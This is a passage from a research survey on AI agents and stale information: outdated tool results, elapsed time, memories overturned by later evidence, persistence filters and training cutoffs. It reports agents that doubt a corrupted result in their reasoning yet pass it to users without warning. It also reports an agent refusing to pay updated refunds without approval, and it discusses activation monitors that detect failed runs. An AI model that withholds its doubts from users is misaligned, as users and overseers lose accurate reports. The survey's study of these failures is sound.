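| Kaynar and colleagues | Same model with and without written reasoning | Fabricated 8.3 points fewer answers |
| Panthi and Abdelfattah | Same model with extended reasoning on and off | No change: completed 27 of 160 tasks either way |

The studies' designs explain part of the difference. Kraishan prompted every agent to work step by step, so even the ordinary models could reason in writing. The study therefore compared a lot of reasoning with a little, while Kaynar and colleagues compared some reasoning with none. Both findings could be right if a little reasoning about a tool's output is enough to catch most of the failures its content can reveal, and more reasoning adds little. Panthi and Abdelfattah's result is consistent with this.

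The way Kraishan measured noticing might explain why his reasoning models noticed less. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) found that agents sometimes questioned a corrupted result in their reasoning, and even stated the correct answer there, but still passed the corrupted content on to the user, rarely with a warning. Kraishan's judge would have missed doubts that an agent did not state. His reasoning models changed their next action 10.4 points more often than the ordinary models, which could be a sign of such doubts. But they did not recover more often, so the extra changes may not have been responses to the problem.

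The effect also varied between models, at 16.6 points for Qwen and a statistically insignificant 4.0 for DeepSeek. Three pairs of models are too few for a general conclusion. To settle the question, researchers would have to test the same model on the same faults with no reasoning, a little, and a lot, and examine both its reasoning and its final answers.

### What a model's internal states reveal

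If agents keep some doubts to themselves, a monitor might find them in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tried this on 660 simulated customer-service runs, in which agents often stopped before the task was done without reporting an error. They recorded the activations just before each action and calculated how far they were from those of successful runs:

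z = ‖(h − μ) / σ‖ / √d

Here h is the list of d activations, and μ and σ are their means and standard deviations in successful runs. A run's score is the highest z of any of its steps.

The score based on activations was higher for a randomly chosen failed run than for a randomly chosen successful one 78.7% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The equivalent figure was 71.6% for counting the agent's steps and 55.1% for comparing the text of the runs. In a smaller sample that excluded runs with tool errors, the figure for activations was only 62.4%. Precision was also low when failures were rare, so Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the score to choose runs for human review.

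Their method detects runs in which the agent failed, not incorrect tool results. Similarly, *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that simple classifiers trained on activations can detect a model's own faulty tool calls, even when the type of error was not in the training data.

Monitors that read a model's activations have a more basic limit with stale values, because the model computes its activations from the text in its context. If a tool returns "12 boxes" and a nurse has since taken one, the text is the same as if all twelve were still there. If the rest of the context is also the same, so are the activations, and a monitor cannot use them to distinguish the two cases. It could detect the stale count only if the number conflicted with something else in the context or with something the model learned in training.

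### Why a stale value is harder to notice

Most of the faults in these experiments were wrong or partial values, not stale ones. A wrong value often contradicts something the agent can see, as when a fuel level exceeds the tank's capacity. A stale value was once correct, so it usually falls in the normal range and agrees with other values recorded at the same time.

Bayes' rule shows how little the content of a reply may reveal:

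odds that it is stale = prior odds × P(this reply if stale) / P(this reply if current)

If a stock count fluctuates around the same level from week to week, last week's count is about as likely to be 12 as today's. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so reading 12 barely changes the odds that the count is stale. The agent is left with the prior odds, which depend on the data's age and how often it changes. The number helps only when the agent knows more, for example that the quantity never falls or that a delivery arrived this morning.

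Experiments with old values are rare partly because, as *ChurnBench* (2026) points out, most benchmarks use data that never changes and so cannot go stale. *ChurnBench* simulates a company's records day by day and logs every change, so the correct answer is known for any date. In a small pilot study, *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) put stale records into agents' memories. The stale records did significant harm in one memory system, while contradictory or distracting records had small effects that were not statistically significant.

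The closest test with real outdated values is on web search. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) asked AI search services about web pages, changed the pages, and asked again. OpenAI's service began giving updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated answers for a day or more. All three largely ignored websites' instructions on how long a copy may be reused. They also stored some failed results. After a broken page was repaired, Anthropic's service kept reporting it as broken for as long as the test ran, up to about 11 hours.

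The researchers also asked for public numbers that only rise, such as the count of blocks in a blockchain, because the answer shows exactly how old the copy is. OpenAI's answers were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. Google's were almost always current.

These tests measured each service as a whole, so they do not show whether the model could have noticed that a page was old. Anthropic's tool returns the time it fetched each page, so a harness can calculate the minimum age of the information and reject a copy that is too old. The other services did not return a fetch time in these tests.

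## Elapsed time and memories that are no longer true

An agent can detect stale information in its context or notes by considering how much time has passed, or by noticing later evidence that conflicts with it. Language models often fail at both, even when the time or the evidence is in their context.

### Why a model sees no time pass

A language model computes nothing between messages. When a user returns to a conversation, the harness sends the model the old text with one new message at the end. If nothing in that text gives the time, the model receives the same input whether the user was away for six seconds or six months.

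The harness can attach a timestamp to every message, but the model still has to use it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tests whether models do, using a dataset called TicToc. Its 76 scenarios differ in how quickly information changes: slowly in 29 (such as airline baggage rules), from time to time in 25 (such as hotel availability), and potentially within seconds or minutes in 22 (such as stock orders). In each of 1,864 conversations, the agent has already fetched some information when the user asks a question that the old result could answer. The agent can answer directly or call the tool again.

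Every conversation comes in three versions that differ only in how long the user waited before the last question. The typical waits are 3 seconds, 3 minutes and 3 hours in a fast-changing scenario, and 3 minutes, 3 days and 3 months in a slow one. At least five people judged each version. Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 versions on which the judges clearly preferred one response, and scored each model as follows:

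score = ½ × (share of "call again" cases in which it called + share of "answer directly" cases in which it did not)

A model that always calls the tool, never calls it, or decides at random gets 50%. A model that calls it in 70% of the cases where people wanted a call, and refrains in 50% of the others, gets 60%.

Without timestamps, most of the 18 models scored close to chance, and the best scored just over 55%. With timestamps, no model exceeded 65%. Most models called tools more often when they had timestamps, even where the judges saw no need. When the elapsed time was similar, they also called tools more often in conversations with more messages, so they may use the number of messages as a rough substitute for time. When the harness calculated the elapsed time and wrote it next to the timestamp, a few models gained 1 to 4 points and most gained nothing. Reasoning hardly helped either,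 and fewer than 4% of the reasoning texts from Qwen3 models contained a timestamp.

A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. A longer prompt, with examples of when to call a tool again, substantially helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but few other models. Training worked better. Cheng and colleagues trained several small open models on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and all improved greatly on 26 scenarios not used in training.

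TicToc measures agreement with people's intuitions, which may be wrong about how often a fact changes, so a model with better estimates could disagree with those people and be right. But better estimates would not explain why the number of messages influenced the models when the elapsed time did not.

### Reading the clock without using it

*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on conversations that resume after a long pause. In one example, a user books a medical check-up for May 6, and the agent's notes record the date and an instruction to fast beforehand. On June 5 the user returns and asks how to plan the evening. The agent should recognize that the date has passed and that it does not know whether the user went.

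The agents had a clock tool. When the request contained no date, four of the five models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and hy3) called the tool in 93.5% of cases. The fifth, qwen3-vl-plus, almost never did. But after the appointment date had passed, 42 of the 92 responses that followed a clock reading still treated the appointment as upcoming.

The four models had correctly answered at least 69 of 70 direct questions about dates. Across several versions of the test, 342 of 346 responses included reasoning that the date had passed, but 116 of those still advised the user as if the appointment were yet to come. This contradiction was common in DeepSeek-V4-Flash (58 of 87 responses) and Qwen3.5 (53 of 88), rare in hy3 (5 of 87) and absent in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (0 of 84), so a model update can apparently remove it.

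A longer absence did not help the models detect the problem. When the harness supplied a clock reading, the models treated the appointment as upcoming in 18 of 93 responses after a 30-day absence and in 30 of 93 after a 120-day absence.

Su and colleagues also varied how much of the work the harness did. The table shows how many responses treated a past appointment as upcoming, compared with matched cases in which the model had to call the clock itself.

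| What the harness supplied | Model on its own | With the addition |
|---|---|---|
| The current date, in the user's request | 71 of 118 | 28 of 118 |
| A completed clock reading | 73 of 124 | 32 of 124 |
| A note that the appointment date had passed | 73 of 123 | 0 of 123 |

In TicToc, by contrast, a note of the elapsed time barely helped. A model that reads "2 hours passed" still has to judge whether two hours matter for a hotel room, while the note about the appointment already includes the conclusion. A harness can supply such a conclusion whenever data has a date, a deadline or an expiry time. For other facts, it needs an estimate of how quickly they change.

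With the note, 102 of the 189 responses that no longer treated the appointment as upcoming contained wording associated with a completed event. Some of this wording was hedged, but the record showed only a booking, and the user might have missed or moved the appointment. A better note would add that the outcome is unknown.

The conversations were synthetic and in Chinese, and language models graded the responses. The agent's notes also included an old plan to rest "tonight" and continue the next day, and some models repeated the plan almost word for word. Notes with absolute dates might cause fewer errors.

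### Supplying the time outside the text

A model can overlook a timestamp in a long context, and an attacker who can add text to the prompt can contradict the timestamp. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) tested a way to give a model the elapsed time without putting it in the text. They converted the elapsed seconds into 31 numbers and used these to adjust the activations of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained only a small addition to the model and kept its own weights fixed.

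The model had to choose one of four actions in situations that combined a rule with the elapsed time. For example, it should reuse a saved copy if the copy was younger than the TTL, and refresh it otherwise.

| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, no time | 37% |
| Untrained model, elapsed time in the prompt | 37% |
| Trained model, no time | 55% |
| Trained model, time through the hidden channel | 93% |
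| Trained model, elapsed time in the prompt | 99% |
| Ordinary code | 100% |

Code scores 100% by definition here, because fixed rules determine the correct answers. Siavoshian and colleagues recommend code for simple checks of expiry times and deadlines. The hidden channel doesn't protect against a wrong clock. When the researchers gave the model the elapsed time from a different example, it chose the action that fitted the wrong time in about 90% of the cases where that action was available and differed from the correct one.

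### Memories overturned by later evidence

Elapsed time only makes a memory doubtful, but new evidence can show that it is no longer true. An agent can easily detect the change when a user writes "I have moved to Portland". *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines a harder case, the implicit conflict, in which a later statement invalidates an earlier memory without mentioning it.

In the main example, a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day, and the assistant stores this. Months later, the user says they broke a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. The message does not mention cycling, but if the user then asks for help with this week's commute, the assistant should not suggest the bicycle.

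Here a change in one fact (the user's health) affects another (the commute). An implicit conflict can also concern a single fact, as when a user who said they lived in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. Assistants usually find memories by searching for text similar in meaning to the request. A question about commuting resembles the memory about cycling more than the one about the basketball accident, so the search favors the stale memory.

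The STALE benchmark contains 400 such conflicts, placed in chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). It tests each conflict with three kinds of question:

- A direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work.
- A question with a false premise takes the old fact for granted, for example by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day".
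- An ordinary request, such as one for a commute plan, mentions neither the old fact nor the new one.

The table shows the percentage of correct responses, averaged over both types of conflict. The last row is for CUPMEM, a memory system that Chao and colleagues designed.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
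| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the nine models tested without a memory system. It usually recognized an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but went along with most questions that assumed the fact was still true. On direct questions, it was correct 92% of the time when the conflict was about the same fact and 69% of the time when the conflict was between different facts. Some of the failures are debatable, since a person with a broken leg may still want to maintain a bicycle. The results date from May 2026 and do not cover the strongest current models.

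### Finding the update and still using the old fact

Better search alone doesn't solve the problem. Chao and colleagues tested five existing memory systems and closely examined the best one, LightMem. For direct questions and false premises, it retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time. Even when it did, 99% of its responses to false premises were wrong.

Agents that carry out tasks show the same gap. In one type of task from *When Does Memory Help?*, a user agrees on a refund in one session and changes the amount in a later one, and the agent must pay the latest amount. In tasks with updated facts like this, the memory search returned the latest value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. The true number may be slightly higher because the automatic check sometimes missed values the agent had reformatted.

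Often the context also contains the old value, and a controlled experiment shows how much harm it can do. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models 74 questions, each with four numbered statements. The prompt explained that higher-numbered statements were newer and replaced any older ones about the same fact. In one condition, the model saw the latest statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, it saw the latest statement, the outdated version and two unrelated ones.

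| Model | Without the outdated version | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 87.8% |

In every additional error, the model chose the outdated value. However, the benchmark's updates often contradict common knowledge. One names Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, which Pierre Beaumarchais wrote. The models may have chosen the older value because it matched their training, and the drop could be smaller for facts that training doesn't cover, such as a changed refund.

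In the same study, giving Qwen2.5 more context also made it less accurate. Its accuracy on a set of 100 questions fell from 45% to 32% when it received up to 512 tokens of retrieved statements instead of 64, even though the latest statement was present every time.

### Deciding validity when a memory is written

If a model struggles to choose between an old and a new fact while it answers, the system can settle the conflict earlier, when the new fact arrives. CUPMEM does this in four steps:

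1. It extracts statements from the new conversation that may change what is true of the user.
2. It collects older memories that these statements could affect. It looks under the same topic and under related ones, so a leg injury leads it to check memories about commuting.
3. A language model decides for each of these memories whether to keep it, replace it, mark it as stale or mark the current state as unknown.
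4. When a question comes in, the system answers from the active memories and treats stale ones as history. If the question assumes a stale fact, the system blocks the assumption.

With the same underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, CUPMEM raised the overall score on STALE from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and prompts with false premises. On ordinary requests, CUPMEM reached 37.5%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without a memory system. Marking the cycling memory as stale does not ensure that the model takes the broken leg into account when it plans a commute.

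A simpler design overwrites old values. *When Does Memory Help?* compared three kinds of memory on tasks with updated facts, using GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in three simulated workplaces. Depending on the model and workplace, agents succeeded in 30% to 95% of tasks with similarity search, 70% to 100% with a store that overwrites old values, and 80% to 100% with a summary that a language model rewrites after each session. In a smaller test with the newer Claude Sonnet 5, agents succeeded in 75% of tasks with search and 100% with either of the other two. Combining the store with search did worse than the store alone, because the search retrieved old values.

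The test also showed that agents can fail to act for reasons other than memory. Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% of the refund tasks even when it had the full transcripts. It quoted the updated amounts but sometimes refused to pay them without a supervisor's approval, because only the user's own messages supported the change. Refusing might be the right decision at a real company.

If an agent overwrites an old memory, it can no longer answer questions about the past, and a wrong update destroys a correct memory. Marking the old memory as stale avoids both problems. It also lets the agent restore the memory if it becomes true again. For example, a broken leg heals, so the memory about cycling may be valid again in a few months, and the system could attach a review date to the injury.

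### Tracking which memories depend on which

When one memory turns out to be wrong, conclusions drawn from it may be wrong too. Suppose an agent stores that a hotel has rooms on January 10, concludes that the hotel suits its user's trip, and decides to book it. If the hotel then sells out, all three memories need attention. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, handle such cases by storing the links between memories. Their method resembles the truth maintenance systems of the late 1970s, AI programs that withdrew a conclusion when the reason for it failed. It works as follows:

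1. A language model compares the new evidence with the stored memories and classifies each relation, for example as a duplicate, an update or unrelated.
2. The system marks a memory that the evidence directly replaces as "superseded". In the example, this is the record of free rooms.
3. It follows the links from that memory. The conclusion that the record supported becomes "needs verification", and the decision that used the conclusion becomes "historical only". Memories without a link stay "active", even if their wording is similar.
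4. For questions about the present, the system prefers active memories, and for questions about the past, it prefers the older ones. If a question assumes a superseded fact, the system warns the answering model.

On a 300-question test, the system answered 99% correctly, compared with 90% for the best rival. A method in which a language model rewrote old memories answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, which confirms the drawback of overwriting.

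Most of PACMI's advantage came from the warning about false assumptions. Without the warning, accuracy fell to 83%. Without step 3, errors rose from 3 to 11, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Each case had only six older memories, and the answering model saw up to five items at a time, so it could usually work out the consequences itself. Links could matter more in a store with thousands of memories.

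People had also supplied the links in advance. Wang and colleagues have not tested whether software can find these links in ordinary notes, which may be the hardest part in practice. When an agent saves a note, the harness could record some of them by storing references to the tool results the agent relied on.

### Rules for recency

When two memories concern the same fact, ordinary code can choose between them. The system has to store each memory with a subject, an attribute, a value and the time of the observation. The rule is then:

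current value = the value with the latest observation time among memories with the same subject and attribute

The harness passes only this value to the model, not the outdated one. In the experiment with four statements, where the numbers gave the order, this rule would have made every case like the easy condition. Poikarayil and colleagues cite a paper by Reddy and Challaram that proposes a deterministic method for the same benchmark. That paper's comparison changed the prompt and other settings as well as the method, so it does not show how much the rule itself contributed.

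The rule must use the time of the observation, since an agent may store yesterday's stock count after this morning's. It must also account for attributes that can have several values, since a second telephone number does not necessarily replace the first. The rule would not detect that the cyclist's commute has changed, because "commutes by bicycle" and "has a broken leg" are different attributes. Code can handle direct replacements reliably and with little compute, but a language model still has to find the indirect ones.

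### Agents with outdated maps

Robots and game-playing agents store facts about places, and these facts also go stale. *When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) measures the consequences in a simple game. The agent has to cross an eight-by-eight grid of ice without stepping into a hole. It has a note for each square, such as "SAFE at (2,5)", but some squares have since changed from ice to hole or the reverse. The agent can also see the whole current grid, as text or as an image.

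Sun and Zhang first asked models which notes were stale and scored the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. When the grids were given as text, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and GLM-5.1 each averaged above 0.88, while two small models, InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B, averaged about 0.22 and 0.31. When the same grids were given as images, Qwen3.6-Plus still scored 0.887, but GPT-4o's score dropped by 0.60 and GLM-5.1's fell to 0.067. GLM-5.1 flagged 4.5% of the notes that called a hole safe and 5.0% of the notes that correctly called a square safe, so its verdicts hardly depended on the image. Its explanations were still fluent and expressed no doubt.

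The models then played the game with the grid shown as text. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in a hole when about 14% of the notes were stale. In the last column, the model first checked the notes in small batches, and the software removed the ones the model judged stale.

| Model | No notes | All notes | Checked notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0 | 74.4 | 31.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0 | 49.6 | 31.2 |
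| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6 | 21.6 | 10.0 |

Every model was less safe with stale notes than with no notes. GPT-4o's fatal games with unchecked notes lasted 8.5 steps on average, compared with 14.5 for its successful ones, which suggests that it followed the notes straight into holes. Removing the stale notes restored most of the lost safety for GPT-4o and Claude. But a perfect filter that used the true state of the grid gave GPT-4o no detectable further benefit, and the model sometimes walked into a visible hole even after the false note was apparently gone.

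The game makes memory look less useful than it is, because an agent that can see the whole grid does not need notes. In a real building, most of the map is out of sight at any moment, so the agent has to estimate which parts of its memory are still true.

### The persistence filter

Robotics has a standard method for estimating whether a memory is still true. Rosen, Mason and Leonard (2016), in *Towards Lifelong Feature-Based Mapping in Semi-Static Environments*, proposed the persistence filter, which keeps a running probability that an object on the map is still there. The filter assumes that the object stays in place for a random length of time and then disappears for good. It also assumes that the robot's detector misses an object that is present with probability M, and reports one that is absent with probability F.

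Let S(t) be the probability that such an object survives until time t, and let p be the probability, after the last look, that it was still there. Before the next look, the filter lowers p to account for the time that has passed:

p′ = p · S(t) / S(t of last look)

Bayes' rule then gives the new probability. If the robot detects the object, it is

p = p′(1 − M) / [p′(1 − M) + (1 − p′)F]

and if the robot does not detect it,

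p = p′M / [p′M + (1 − p′)(1 − F)]

The filter stores only the latest p and its time, so each update takes the same small amount of work, however long the history is. If objects disappear at a constant rate r, the ratio S(t) / S(t of last look) is e^(−r × elapsed time), the same exponential as in the formula for expiry times.

Suppose a hospital robot has mapped a cart in a corridor. Carts stay for 10 days on average and leave at a constant rate. M is 10% and F is 5%. The table shows the probability that the cart is still there, if the robot was certain it was there when it last looked.

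| Time since last look | Before looking | Cart detected | Cart not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 5 days | 61% | 97% | 14% |
| 20 days | 14% | 74% | 1.6% |

If the detector misses the cart a minute after it was last seen, it is far more likely that the detector failed than that the cart left. If the detector misses it after five days, the cart is probably gone. Deleting an object after a single miss would therefore be wrong in the first case, while waiting for several misses in a row would be slow in the second.

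The calculation assumes that detection errors are independent. If a bed blocks the view of the cart, ten looks in a row will all miss it, and the filter will wrongly conclude that the cart has left. The filter should count such looks as one, or the robot should look from another angle.

An agent could use the same calculation for its notes. If it has stored a server's address and a connection fails, the address may be out of date, or the server may be restarting. A failure one minute after the last successful connection points to a restart, while a failure six months after it makes a change of address much more plausible.

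The original filter cannot represent an object that returns, such as a car that leaves its parking space every morning. *Perpetua* (2025) adds a second filter for reappearance and combines the two to predict when an object will be there. The original filter also requires someone to choose the survival curve S. *PreSIST* (2026) uses a vision-language model to predict how long each object will stay put, so a robot has an estimate before it has watched the object for long. *Which Objects Stay?* (2026) starts from an estimate based on objects that look similar and then learns a separate rate for each object.

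## Training cutoffs and the current date

The persistence filter requires a record of when the agent last observed a fact. A language model has no such record for facts it learned in training, so the nearest substitute is the knowledge cutoff its developer publishes. An agent can estimate how long its knowledge has been aging by comparing that date with today's. But the published cutoff only roughly indicates what a model learned, and a model without a clock often gets today's date wrong.

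### Why a model's knowledge has no single end date

Developers usually state one cutoff for the whole model, although the training text comes from sources of very different ages. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, proposed measuring a separate "effective cutoff" for each source. They used perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a high probability to a text:

perplexity = e^(−average log-probability per token)

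"Dated Data: Tracing Knowledge Cutoffs in Large Language Models" measures a model's perplexity on monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

The open model RedPajama had a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia in its training data, but its effective cutoff was in mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in that data were versions from before 2023. Cheng and colleagues found two reasons for this. Developers train on snapshots of the web, and a snapshot from 2023 still contains copies of Wikipedia articles from as early as 2016. Programs that remove duplicates also miss copies that differ by a few characters, so the data contains many old versions of an article but only one copy of the newest.

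Deliberate repetition can have the opposite effect. The Pile, a training dataset, includes the same March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on the dataset had a sharp effective cutoff in that month. One of these models, Pythia, had an earlier effective cutoff when trained on a version of the dataset without the duplicates.

Training data also covers the most recent period thinly, because people keep writing about a year long after it ends. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues counted phrases such as "In 2015" in the training data for OLMo 2, an open model with a cutoff of December 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of training and 2010 in the second.

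A model's knowledge may also extend up to a few months past its stated cutoff, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025).

### Measuring a cutoff from outside

To calculate perplexity, researchers need the probabilities a model assigns to a text, and many commercial services do not reveal them. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, estimate the cutoff from a model's answers alone:

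1. They gathered about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model write some 8,400 questions about them. By hand, they selected 1,713 whose answers nobody could have predicted, or about seven for each week.
2. They put every question to the model under test and told it to write "I don't know" instead of speculating.
3. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one.
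4. A program put the scores in order of the events' dates and searched for sudden drops in the average.

The program in step 4 uses a changepoint method called PELT. In its usual form for shifts in an average, PELT divides the series into segments so as to minimize

total squared distance of scores from their segment's average + β × number of changepoints

where β is a penalty that prevents the program from adding a changepoint for every random wobble. Suppose that a model averages 1.7 on 100 questions and 0.3 on the next 100. Splitting the series there reduces the squared distance by 98, which easily justifies a changepoint. If the averages were 1.7 and 1.6, the reduction would be only 0.5.

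The table compares the results with the developers' dates and with the models' own answers when asked for their cutoff.

| Model | Developer | Model itself | Measured changepoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | late 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Feb 2023, May 2024 |
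| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 |

The developers' dates are mostly close to the last changepoint, or a few months after it. The models' own answers are much less reliable and usually too early.

Many models have two changepoints. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 until December 2024 and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such models were trained in several phases on different data. But at least eleven models from nine developers have their first changepoint in the second half of February 2023, and it seems unlikely that nine developers ended a training phase in the same two weeks. The questions may become harder at that point, or the developers may share a source that has less material from then on.

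The method also cannot fully separate ignorance from caution. A model trained to decline questions about recent events scores low on them even if it knows the answers.

A comparison with another benchmark shows that a model's cutoff can differ by years between topics. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on US economic figures, stock prices and interest rate decisions. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to the level of guessing for data after the second quarter of 2021, more than two years before its last changepoint for news. An agent that relied on the declared cutoff of December 2023 would assume its financial knowledge was ten quarters more recent than it was.

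### Knowing the year without being told

Even with an accurate training cutoff, an agent must determine what year it is, which facts it has, and which of them may have changed. A model can do one of these without being able to do the others.

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested a model's knowledge of the current year in two ways. They asked it what year it was, and they gave it phrases such as "In 2019 there" to see whether it was more likely to continue with a past form ("was", "were") or with "is", "are" or "will". The first year for which the past form was less likely is the year the model implicitly treats as the present.

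Across 13 models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, the year implied by grammar was within 10 months of the training cutoff on average. Asking for the year directly worked only after further training on example conversations. Before this training, the average answer from a small version of OLMo 2 was 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years between different wordings of the question. Afterwards, the answer was always 2023. Adding 200 to every year in the example conversations changed the answer to 2223, so the answer depended largely on the years in those examples.

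Even a perfect estimate of the cutoff is usually a poor estimate of today's date, because people use a model only after its release. Suppose a model's data ends in January 2025, the developer releases it in May 2025, and people use it steadily for a year. The best single guess for the date of a conversation is then November 2025, ten months after the cutoff. That guess can still be wrong by six months, an error the agent can avoid by checking a clock.

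### Knowing which facts one has

Qian and colleagues compared what models know with what they claim to know, using 2,226 dated facts from 1999 to 2026. For most questions, the model chose among four values. A separate version listed each value twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once as a guess, so the model's choice also showed whether it claimed to know.

A model could often answer correctly by repeating the previous month's figure, so the researchers excluded such cases from the accuracy scores and weighted rate increases, cuts and unchanged rates equally. Random guessing would score about 27%.

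| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it denies knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |

GPT-5 seems to know twice as much as it claims, but some of its correct answers are lucky guesses. If a model knows a share k of the facts and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + 0.27 × (1 − k), and therefore

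k = (accuracy − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27)

This gives 67% for GPT-5, 37% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 32% for GPT-4o and 22% for Llama. GPT-5 still knows far more than it claims, while the gaps for DeepSeek and GPT-4o shrink to about 10 points. Llama claims to know more than twice as many facts as it does. (The comparison is approximate, because the claims cover all 2,226 facts and the accuracy scores only 1,340.)

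A multiple-choice test also credits partial knowledge. GPT-5 chose the right closing price for Intel's shares in January 2021, $55.51, but answered that it did not know the price. A model that remembers only the approximate price can rule out some options, so "I do not know this value" may be accurate. The gap was in fact largest for stock prices, where GPT-5 was right 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of the values.

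Hidden knowledge is the main danger when testing a model's forecasts, because the model may be remembering an outcome it appears to predict. For an agent at work, the greater danger is claiming to know about events after its knowledge ends. GPT-5's claims ended in the same quarter as its knowledge, and it denied knowing any of the 231 scored facts from after that quarter. Llama kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance, and it still claimed to know 22% of later facts.

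### Recognizing that a fact may have changed

A question about a new event is a relatively easy case, because the model has no answer in memory and can notice this. Models still differ widely in how often they decline to answer. In *LLMLagBench*, on questions about news from after each model's last changepoint, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99%, Claude Sonnet 4 95%, GPT-OSS-120B 32% and the small Gemma 3 4B 13%.

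Changes to known facts are harder to notice because the model has an answer, and nothing about that answer shows that it is out of date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood needed medical attention. The EU had made that level its legal limit in February 2024, after the model's cutoff. The model answered from older, less strict American standards, without expressing doubt or raising the possibility that the rules had changed. The example is not a pure case of staleness, since the EU limit does not apply in American factories.

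A model can sometimes infer a change that happened after its training cutoff, perhaps from a trend or an announced plan. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) collected 225 facts that changed after February 16, 2026, the latest reported cutoff among the models it tested. Without a search tool, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the new value for 24 of 103 open questions. An agent would need to search to answer the other 77% correctly.

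Models with a search tool do not always use it when they should. After the US attack on Caracas in January 2026, Wired asked ChatGPT a question about it. Researchers later repeated the question, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The developer is unlikely to have retrained the model so quickly, so Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* attributes the difference to inconsistent decisions about when to search.

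To make such decisions well, a model has to judge how quickly an answer changes. *It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah et al., 2025), a survey of research on time-dependent questions, describes a test set for this called RecencyQA. It classifies questions by how long their answers stay valid and whether this depends on the context.

### What a date in the system prompt changes

The system prompt, which is the text that a developer or harness places before the user's first message, often includes the current date. Including it is an easy way to correct the year a model states. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a small model with a year in its system prompt, then tried 351 different years. The model named the right year in 94.6% of cases, but its choice of tense matched that year in only 1.7%. After "In 2021 there", it still chose between past and future as if the year were close to 2023. Among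 newer models, Qwen3.5-9B always named the right year, but its tense matched in only 1.1% of cases. The larger Qwen3.5-27B used the matching tense in 53.3%.

This split might help explain why agents that read a clock correctly can still treat a past appointment as upcoming, though the study did not test that. A mismatch in verb tense may also do little harm on its own.

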